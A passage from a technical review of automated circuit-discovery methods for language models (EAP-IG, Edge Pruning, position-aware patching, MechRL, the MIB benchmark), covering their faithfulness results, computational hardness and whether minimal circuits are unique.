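where x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the lists of numbers with which the model represents their tokens. The sum runs from k = 1 to m. EAP-IG feeds the model m blends of the two prompts, from mostly corrupted to fully clean, and averages the gradients. Hanna and colleagues used five steps. In the example, five steps would sample the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, for an average of 0.4 and an estimated effect of 0.8. This is short of the true value of 1, but much better than 0.

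EAP-IG has another source of error in a real model because blending the prompts changes every activation at once. The gradients therefore aren't measured along the path a single edge would take if the rest of the model stayed clean, and the guarantee for a single value no longer holds. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's. However, EAP-IG's scores correlated better with those effects on all six tasks they tried, and it was better at identifying roughly the 50 most important edges. They attribute the method's more faithful circuits to this.

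The difference was largest on tasks where EAP left out an essential early connection. In one, GPT-2 small had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". When Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 100 or 200 edges from EAP's scores, many of the heads had no inputs. A head without inputs carries no information about the clean prompt, so they removed these heads and any edges that then led nowhere, which left the circuits empty. EAP-IG avoided this problem by giving a high score to an edge the task needs, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP layer.

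EAP and EAP-IG also face obstacles besides saturation. On IOI, circuits built from true patching effects quickly recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while those built with EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% when logit difference was the score. This shortfall disappeared when EAP-IG used KL divergence instead, which it can do because it also takes gradients on blended prompts, where the divergence is not at its minimum. Researchers still use EAP-IG widely. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), for example, uses it to choose which parts of a model to edit.

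In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argued that a straight path takes too many of its steps in flat regions. For one edge in the IOI task, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. EAP-GP instead starts from the clean value and, at each step, moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted value. It then averages the gradients along this path. Every step has the same length, however small the gradient, so a nearly flat region doesn't slow it down. It would still stop in a perfectly flat region, such as at a = 2 in the example above, where small moves in either direction leave the output unchanged, so it would have no direction to follow.

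With 97.5% of the edges removed from GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance each circuit kept and how long the search took:

| Method | Performance kept, IOI | Performance kept, Greater-Than | Time, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

A later comparison contradicts this ranking. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tested both methods on IOI and Greater-Than in two models, one of them trained to be robust. EAP-IG did better in every case. On IOI, its overall faithfulness across circuit sizes was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one, while EAP-GP scored −0.97 and −0.70. Choosing edges so that each circuit stayed connected did not change the outcome. A gap this wide suggests that the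 results depend on the graph or on implementation details. EAP-GP's advantage over EAP-IG therefore remains doubtful, and EAP-GP takes nearly five times as long.

### Learned masks

Even measuring each edge's individual effect exactly would not be enough to find the best circuit, because edges interact. Suppose two edges carry the values a and b, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is min(a + b, 1). Corrupting either edge alone leaves the output at 1, so each edge has an individual effect of 0. A method that ranks edges by these effects would discard both, and the output would fall to 0.

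ACDC avoids this mistake by testing the second edge after removing the first. But if the effects of two edges cancel out, ACDC keeps both, because removing either one alone changes the output and ACDC never tests removing them together.

A learned mask can handle both cases. It places a gate z on each part of the graph, with a value between 0 and 1. In Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, every edge has a gate, and the input of component i becomes

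Σⱼ [zⱼᵢyⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)ỹⱼ]

where yⱼ is the output of component j in the current run and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A gate at 1 leaves the edge in the circuit, a gate at 0 ablates it, and a gate in between mixes the two values. The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the gates to minimise

(KL divergence from the full model) + (penalty on the number of edges)

All the gates are active in the same run, so the gradient for one gate depends on the current state of the others. In the example of two interchangeable edges, suppose the loss is the amount by which the output falls short of 1, plus a penalty of 0.1 for each open gate. The loss is 0.2 with both edges, 0.1 with one and 1 with neither, so the best mask keeps one. With the two edges that cancel, training can close both gates by equal amounts, which lowers the penalty without changing the output, so both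 edges are eventually removed. For capability removal, however, a mask that keeps only one of two interchangeable edges omits a backup that a developer would also have to cut.

Gates can also stay half open, but a circuit must either include or exclude each edge. In the example with interchangeable edges, two gates at 0.5 would also give an output of 1. During training, Edge Pruning samples each gate from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1, and training can shift the balance between the two. At the end, it sets each gate to 0 or 1 using a cut-off such as 0.5. The penalty is tied to a target for the share of edges to remove, which rises steadily during training. Bhaskar and colleagues also had to add a gate for each component's whole output, because the search had difficulty reaching very small circuits with edge gates alone.

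Subnetwork Probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush published in 2021, used learned masks before Edge Pruning did. It was designed to find where a model stores linguistic information, and it puts its gates on components such as attention heads instead of on edges. Conmy and colleagues adapted it for their comparison with ACDC. They changed its goal to matching the full model's output and made closed gates pass on corrupted values instead of zeros. The resulting circuit includes every edge between two remaining components, so the method cannot drop one connection of a head and keep another.

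Training the mask may also create a new solution instead of finding the model's own. As a control, Conmy and colleagues ran the methods on a reset network that could not do the induction task. All of them did much better on the trained network, as expected. But Subnetwork Probing could still improve its score on the reset network, especially when it replaced values with zeros, which suggests that it is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

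Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges, and the researchers tested the circuits on prompts not used in the search. Lower divergence means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | Too slow to run | – |
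| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly grew with the number of examples because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps. EAP has to process every example, so it was no longer faster on the large set. The comparison used the original EAP, not EAP-IG, so it probably overstates how much worse gradient estimates have to be. On easier tasks, where all the IOI prompts followed one template or the model only had to choose between "he" and "she", the three methods were about equally faithful unless the circuits were very small. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that judging edges separately works well enough on tasks this simple.

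The main drawback of Edge Pruning is its memory use. A normal transformer keeps only the running total in its residual stream, but in Edge Pruning every component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the software has to store each output separately. Bhaskar and colleagues applied the method to a 13-billion-parameter model using 32 H100 chips. They suggest running a fast method such as EAP first to reduce the load.

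Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried this combination, which they call HAP, in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. EAP scores all the edges and discards only the least promising, and Edge Pruning then searches the rest. On IOI in GPT-2 small, HAP took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds Edge Pruning took alone. The circuits were almost equally good, with a KL divergence of 0.188 for HAP and 0.190 for Edge Pruning, though HAP's agreed slightly less with the manual circuit.

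HAP also kept four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. EAP alone did not recover all four when it had to produce a small circuit. These heads affect the output only through other heads, which, according to Gu and colleagues, gives them low individual scores. A lenient first cut keeps them in place until Edge Pruning can evaluate them together with those other heads. But even a lenient cut would remove an edge that EAP wrongly scores at exactly zero, as in the saturation example, and Edge Pruning could not restore it. Gu and colleagues tested only this one task and model and did not tune the cut-off.

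### Circuits that distinguish positions

The methods so far usually don't distinguish between token positions. If a head matters at the second "John" in an IOI prompt, the circuit includes it at "store" as well. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes when an edge's scores are summed across positions. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of 0, so the search may drop it although it matters greatly at both. An edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions has a total of 3, so it outranks one that scores 2 at a single position and 0 elsewhere.

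They measured both effects on IOI in GPT-2 small. Summing absolute scores, which cannot cancel, changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they changed the sample of prompts. Ranking edges by their highest score at any position instead of their total changed 17.5%.

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) gives each edge a separate score at each position. It also needs edges between positions, because attention heads move information from one token to another. A head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier position, which determines how much it attends to that position. It then copies from the corresponding "value" vectors. PEAP corrupts one of these vectors, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient, as EAP does for an ordinary edge.

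Combining scores from many prompts is harder when the search scores each token position separately, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and combine the scores for matching spans. "War" and "Black Plague" can then be treated as the same position in the circuit despite their different lengths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, can write and apply the labels. It did better when also told which tokens most affected the studied model's output, and the resulting circuits were then about as faithful as those based on labels written by people.

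On Greater-Than, the position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Much of this reduction comes from not having to include each edge at every position. The circuits are still more informative, because they show where in the sentence each step happens. For capability removal, they could show that an unwanted behaviour uses a head at only one kind of position, though deleting the head's weights would still affect every position. The method requires every prompt to contain the same spans in the same order, which limits its use on ordinary text.

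### Training a network to prune

All these algorithms start from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka's method, MechRL, instead trains a single network, called a policy, to prune GPT-2 small for many behaviours. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. At each step, the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. After each cut, one forward pass measures the faithfulness f of the remaining circuit, where 1 means it matches the full model perfectly and 0 means it does no better than cutting every edge.

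The reward for a cut is the change it makes in

Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ·max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, K is the number at the start, and τ is now the target for faithfulness. The first part rises as the circuit shrinks. The second part is zero while the circuit meets the target and becomes a heavy penalty once it falls below. Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours, which were four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and the Python documentation task.

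With its weights frozen, the policy then pruned for seven behaviours that were not used in its training. It reached a faithfulness of 0.997 on choosing a pronoun to match a name and 0.826 on a simple syllogism. For six of the seven behaviours, its circuits contained most or all of the components that earlier researchers had identified as important. Ablating the circuits reduced faithfulness to about zero, which shows that the behaviours depended on them, but this test did not measure harm to other abilities.

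Training the policy briefly on each new behaviour improved the results. The syllogism circuit shrank from 1,175 edges to 290, while its faithfulness rose to 0.92. Khadka also trained new policies from scratch on the same behaviours, for more than twice as long. On six of the seven behaviours, the new policies found circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large, with similar or lower faithfulness. This is good evidence that the original policy had learned something about pruning that applies beyond the circuits it was trained on.

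The trained pruning policy is not yet a better way to find a particular circuit. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. For pronouns, its circuit had 67 edges, while the policy's had 390. The exception was naming a country's capital, where ACDC never reached the target faithfulness of 0.9. The frozen policy needs about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training it took around 600,000, so it would have to be used on about a hundred behaviours before it saved any computation. Training the policy further on each behaviour takes about 40,000 passes, more than ACDC needs to search from scratch.

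MechRL also relies on EAP-IG to reduce the graph from about 32,000 edges to 3,000 before the policy begins. The policy corrects some of EAP-IG's errors. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept scored too low to be included in a circuit of the same size built from EAP-IG scores alone, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours. But the policy cannot recover an edge that EAP-IG has removed. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidate edges, too many for the policy to search.

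## How much have the algorithms improved?

At first, researchers judged search algorithms, including ACDC and EAP, by how well their circuits matched ones that people had found by hand. But the manual circuits are an unreliable standard. The IOI circuit is incomplete, for example, so an algorithm can score worse for finding a real part that the manual search missed. Researchers also found these circuits partly through activation patching, so an algorithm based on patching may match them because it misses the same parts. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found inputs on which published circuits behave differently from the full model, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) notes.

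### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, whose main tests need no hand-drawn circuit. They measure how well an algorithm's circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour at many circuit sizes. There are four tasks:

- IOI
- adding or subtracting two numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions with the answer in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
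- the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions divided into Easy and Challenge

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, where B stands for billion parameters. GPT-2 small is tested only on IOI, because it gets about 3% of the ARC questions right and a circuit for a task the model can't do would mean little. Each clean prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, and some of the test data is private so that nobody can tune an algorithm to it.

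The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer to the clean prompt and the right answer to the corrupted one, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. It can score above 1, because a logit difference has no upper limit.

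An algorithm that ranks edges gives a circuit of any size, so Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against the share k of edges in the circuit and compute two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better, so it favours circuits made only of parts that help the model do the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and it penalises circuits for outperforming the model as well as for falling short. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Mueller and colleagues estimate both areas by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joining the points with straight lines.

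Suppose an algorithm picks edges at random, and its circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 50%. The full model, at 100%, has a faithfulness of 1.

| Range of sizes | Width | Average distance from 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 50% | 0.499 | 1 | 0.499 |
| 50% to 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The CMD is 0.749, almost exactly the 0.75 that Mueller and colleagues measured for random selection on IOI in GPT-2 small.

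CMD gives very little weight to circuits small enough for a person to read. If an algorithm's circuits were useless up to 1% of the edges and perfect from 2%, its CMD would be only 0.014. In GPT-2 small, 1% is more than 300 edges, while the Greater-Than circuit that ACDC found had 68. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, average over sizes on a logarithmic scale instead, which gives small circuits much more weight.

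### Results by method and task

Mueller and colleagues' CMD scores differ widely between methods and tasks. Lower scores are better, and a dash means they did not run the method because it was too slow.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
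| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients on nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The best CMD scores on IOI and arithmetic are so close to 0 that the metric can hardly show further progress. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) introduces a different kind of method and reports scores about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG, which were already between 0.00 and 0.03 on IOI.

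ARC leaves more room for improvement. On the Challenge questions, the best score was 0.18, and EAP-IG did slightly worse than the simpler EAP. Model size can't fully explain this, because both methods scored 0.01 on IOI in the same Llama model. ARC questions vary much more than IOI prompts, which follow templates. The corrupted ARC prompts also only reorder or relabel the answers without changing the science, so an algorithm could get a perfect score and still miss parts of the model that recall the relevant facts.

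Patching every edge, which EAP approximates, worked best on IOI in GPT-2 but did badly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts because the method is so slow. The method also misses interactions between edges. Information flow routes scores edges by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, without any patching. It did worse than random selection on ARC Challenge.

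Some of the differences come from the benchmark's rules. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, which disadvantages methods that select nodes. The tests also ablate with values from corrupted prompts, which favours searches that do the same. When EAP used averages instead, its score on IOI in GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

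### A model with a known circuit

The most direct test is to run an algorithm on a model whose circuit is known in advance. InterpBench is a collection of models, each trained to contain a specified circuit. Following InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do IOI with a circuit they chose. They measured the probability that an algorithm ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

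A slower version of EAP-IG that blends activations layer by layer scored highest, at 0.81. Even this method ranked the average circuit edge below 19% of the edges outside the circuit. The usual EAP-IG, which did best overall on CMD, scored 0.71, the same as information flow routes. EAP scored 0.73 with corrupted values and 0.78 with averages, although corrupted values did better on CMD. Patching every edge scored 0.28, worse than guessing.

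These results come from a single model, and a circuit trained into a network may differ from circuits that arise naturally. But they give reason not to treat a CMD of 0.03 as proof that an algorithm has found nearly all the right edges.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to compete on the benchmark in 2025. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that three teams, all building on existing ideas, entered eight methods for finding circuits.

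*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined several algorithms. Its best entry averaged the edge scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and a run of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. On IOI in GPT-2, this raised CPR from EAP-IG's 1.89 to 2.43 on the private test set, and from 1.85 to 2.23 on the public one. Across the three model-task combinations tested, average CPR on the private set rose from 1.59 to 1.83, but average CMD stayed at 0.03, so the circuits did the task better without matching the full model more closely.

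Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how to choose edges from them. They found that 9.1% of the edges for IOI in GPT-2 had a positive score on some samples of prompts and a negative one on others, so it was unclear whether these edges helped or hurt. They tried three changes:

- They recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the data and dropped edges without a consistent sign.
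- They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores.
- They used integer linear programming, a technique for finding the best set of yes-or-no choices under fixed constraints, to find the connected circuit with the highest total score.

The gains were small. On the public test set, the chosen combination raised CPR on IOI from 2.49 to 2.51 in GPT-2 and from 2.27 to 2.51 in Qwen, but lowered it from 5.62 to 5.45 in Gemma. Integer linear programming found circuits with much higher total edge scores than the usual method, which adds the best edges one at a time, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. This suggests that inaccurate edge scores are now a bigger problem than how algorithms use those scores to choose edges.

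The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its method did well on IOI in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, but its CMD in Qwen was 0.57. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner. No team submitted results for ARC Challenge, the hardest case. Small differences in CPR should also be interpreted cautiously, because baselines vary between papers. Nikankin and colleagues' baseline for IOI in GPT-2 was 2.49, while Mueller and colleagues had reported 1.85 for EAP-IG on the same test set. That gap is larger than the improvement from combining algorithms.

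### The leaderboard in 2026

In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger improvement with a new method, MAttr. It topped the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns a score for every edge or component. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, ablates the lower-ranked parts to varying degrees, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. One training run therefore gives a ranking that works for circuits of all sizes.

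On validation data for IOI in GPT-2, MAttr's CPR was 10.59 and EAP-IG's was 2.02, but a circuit that matched the model would score 1. Averaged over sizes, MAttr's circuits moved the logit difference more than ten times as far from its fully ablated value as the whole model does. Conmy and colleagues saw the same kind of overshooting on IOI.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. They added compactness, a measure of how often the circuit scores the right answer higher, with more weight given to small circuits. When the methods ranked nodes, MAttr averaged a CPR of 2.06 on validation data, compared with 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps. The two nearly tied on compactness, at 0.48 and 0.47.

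Vaidyanathan and colleagues confirmed in October 2026 that most of MAttr's lead in CPR comes from circuits whose effect exceeds the full model's. They compared its node-level circuits with those of JuntaLearner, their own method for learning which sets of components have the largest effect when patched together. CMD, where lower is better, averaged about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr across the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr's score is worse than that of random selection, but this overstates the problem because CMD penalizes a circuit with twice the model's effect as much as one with no effect. When the researchers capped faithfulness at 1 and gave small circuits more weight, MAttr did better than JuntaLearner.

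They also measured how much removing a circuit damages the full model, which matters more for capability removal. In their main experiments, they ranked the attention heads of three models on five tasks. A score of 1 would mean that removing even a small circuit did as much damage as ablating every head. A second score subtracts the average damage to other tasks.

| Method | Damage to the task | After subtracting damage to other tasks |
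|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Patching heads one at a time, the oldest and simplest of these methods, did almost exactly as well as JuntaLearner, the newest. JuntaLearner's advantage is speed on larger models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1 8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while patching every head took 97 minutes. In the two smaller models, it was slower than patching.

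Fast estimates are also getting more accurate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for how the gradient changes. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the correction raised the overlap between the estimated and true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. It improved results on the benchmark substantially but unevenly, with IOI in Gemma as the main exception.

### Do features make better parts?

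Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would produce parts that are easier to understand than neurons and attention heads. These networks are trained to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The benchmark's second track tests whether such features isolate a concept, such as which position in a list holds the right answer. Researchers patch the chosen features and check whether the output changes as it should if only that concept had changed.

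Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, their term for the individual numbers in an activation. In tests on the position of the right answer in ARC Easy, swapping neurons in Gemma gave the expected output 63% of the time on average across layers, compared with 54% for swapping sparse autoencoder features. Distributed alignment search reached 76%, but it learns directions in the activations only for concepts that researchers specify in advance, so it can't replace a method that discovers features by itself.

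### How far the tests are from current models

The largest model in any of these comparisons is Llama-3.1 8B, from 2024. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used much newer systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to debug their code and run their experiments, but studied only GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are also far simpler than what current models do. Most need only a one-token answer, and the score compares two possible answers at a single position. A developer might want to remove an ability such as writing working code for a cyberattack, which involves thousands of tokens and has no single right answer to compare with a wrong one.

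## Can the smallest circuit be computed, and is there only one?

Benchmarks rank search algorithms, but they don't show how far the best one's result is from the smallest faithful circuit. Measuring that gap would require computing the smallest circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues proved is NP-hard. This almost certainly means that no algorithm can do it quickly for every network.

### What makes the problem hard

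Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n², where doubling n quadruples the time. Trying every subset of n neurons takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra neuron doubles the time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. These include many scheduling and routing problems for which decades of research have found no fast algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

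Adolfi and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a separate part. Their results for a single input include:

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find at most u neurons that reproduce the model's output by themselves | NP-hard |
| Find at most u neurons whose ablation changes the model's output | NP-hard |
| Find at most u neurons that include part of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
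| Count the sufficient circuits | At least as hard |
| Check that the output survives the loss of any k neurons from a chosen set | Hard in general, feasible if the set is small |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't lose | Fast |

Capability removal therefore faces the same obstacle as understanding, since finding the smallest set of neurons to delete is also NP-hard.

Requiring a circuit to match the model on every possible input makes the problem even harder. Anyone can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but checking it on all inputs means showing that it never disagrees with the model. Adolfi and colleagues use this difference in difficulty to help explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail on other inputs.

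Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity, such as the size of the answer, stays small. Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding the smallest circuit is very unlikely to be one of them, even if the network is shallow and the circuit has only a few neurons. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 neurons from 1,000, and about 166 times as many ways to choose 6.

Finding a circuit that is nearly the smallest is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or one as close to it in proportion as the user likes. This holds even for algorithms that are allowed random choices or occasional errors.

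### An easier target

The last problem in the table is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one known breaking point, a part whose removal makes the circuit fail.

A fast way to find one is to list the parts in any order and remove the first half. If the remaining circuit still works, the next test removes the first three-quarters, and if not, the first quarter. The search keeps halving the range until it finds a part where the circuit still works with all the earlier parts removed but fails when that part is removed too. For the graph of GPT-2 small with 32,923 edges, this would take at most 16 tests.

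This is a weak guarantee. If the first part on the list is indispensable, every test fails and the search returns the whole network, which still counts as quasi-minimal. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones reliably. They think this explains why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts and why its performance varies so much between tasks and settings.

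NP-hardness describes the worst case. A trained network might be structured so that its smallest circuit is easy to find, and a fast search might find that circuit without proving it is the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the poor results of existing methods count against it. That evidence is indirect, because a bad method can also fail on an easy problem. Their proofs apply most directly to searches over single neurons, including those in a transformer's MLP layers, and less directly to searches over attention heads.

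Some of the hard problems may also be solvable in practice. The single-input version of circuit search can be translated into satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Satisfiability is hard in the worst case, but programs can solve many instances of it.

### Proving that a circuit is faithful

Most searches test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a continuous range. They joined a copy of the circuit to the full model, gave both the same input, and asked the verifier to prove that

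|f_G(z) − f_C(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of x

Here f_G and f_C are the outputs of the model and the circuit, x is an image, and δ is the largest difference allowed. For a classifier, the outputs compared are the logits of the correct class. The range contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε, which is more images than any sample could cover.

Hadad and colleagues ran the same greedy search twice on four small image models, each time removing any part that the circuit could lose and still pass the test. One version tested each candidate circuit on a small batch of images, usually three, and the other required a proof for the ranges around those images. They then checked how many of the sampled circuits were faithful across the whole range:

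| Dataset | Parts in model | Average circuit size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits faithful across the range | Time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 180 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s / 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s / 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s / 2,971 s |

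All the proved circuits passed and were only slightly larger. Most of the sampled circuits failed on images almost identical to those used to find them. But the proofs took thousands of times as long, even for models this small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only small changes to particular images, whereas a circuit for a task such as IOI would have to work on many quite different prompts.

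### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four degrees of minimality. They illustrate them with a network that combines six signals by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Two identical signals therefore cancel out. The network has inputs x₁ and x₂, and its six parts are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂.

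| Type of circuit | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network is smaller | v₁ |

The full network is quasi-minimal because it fails without v₁, but it isn't locally minimal because it still works without v₆. The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ is locally minimal, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together because v₁ is enough on its own.

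A greedy search that tries removing each of n parts once needs n tests. To guarantee local minimality, it has to repeat until a full pass removes nothing, which can take about n²/2 tests. For the 32,923 edges of GPT-2 small, that would be up to 542 million tests.

One pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit. Any smaller circuit inside the final one lacks some part p. When the search tried removing p, the remaining parts failed the test, and they included all the parts of that smaller circuit. Under monotonicity, every subset of a failing set also fails, so the smaller circuit can't be faithful.

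Another of their algorithms searches for the smallest faithful circuit. It deletes each part, then each pair, then each triple, and records the sets whose deletion makes the network unfaithful. The rule that links circuits and cuts implies that every faithful circuit contains at least one part from each recorded set. The smallest collection that includes a part from each set is therefore no larger than the smallest faithful circuit. If that collection is faithful, it is the smallest circuit.

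On MNIST, the greedy search found some circuits as small as this lower bound, which proves that no smaller ones exist. With 31 neurons, there are only 4,991 sets of up to three to delete, compared with about 6 trillion in the GPT-2 small graph.

*Certified Circuits* offers a different guarantee, that the circuit stays the same when the dataset changes within set limits. It warns that a certified circuit may still capture only part of the model's computation. A search can also return the same circuit every time even when many other circuits would also work.

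### How many explanations fit one network?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation. It distinguishes two strategies. "Where-then-what", which most circuit discovery research uses, first finds a circuit and then works out what its parts compute. "What-then-where" starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for parts of the network that carry it out.

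The researchers trained networks small enough to test every candidate. In one that computed XOR, 85 different circuits reproduced the output perfectly. Each had about 536 possible interpretations on average, giving more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. Starting from algorithms instead, the researchers found 159 ways to map them onto the network. Larger networks allowed more explanations, and a test with handwritten digits found 3,209 valid circuits.

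The what-then-where strategy can also match a network to an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. Testing for a match requires a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also found maps that scored 100% on IOI in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Allowing only linear maps avoids this result, but it assumes that models store information linearly, and some evidence suggests they don't always.

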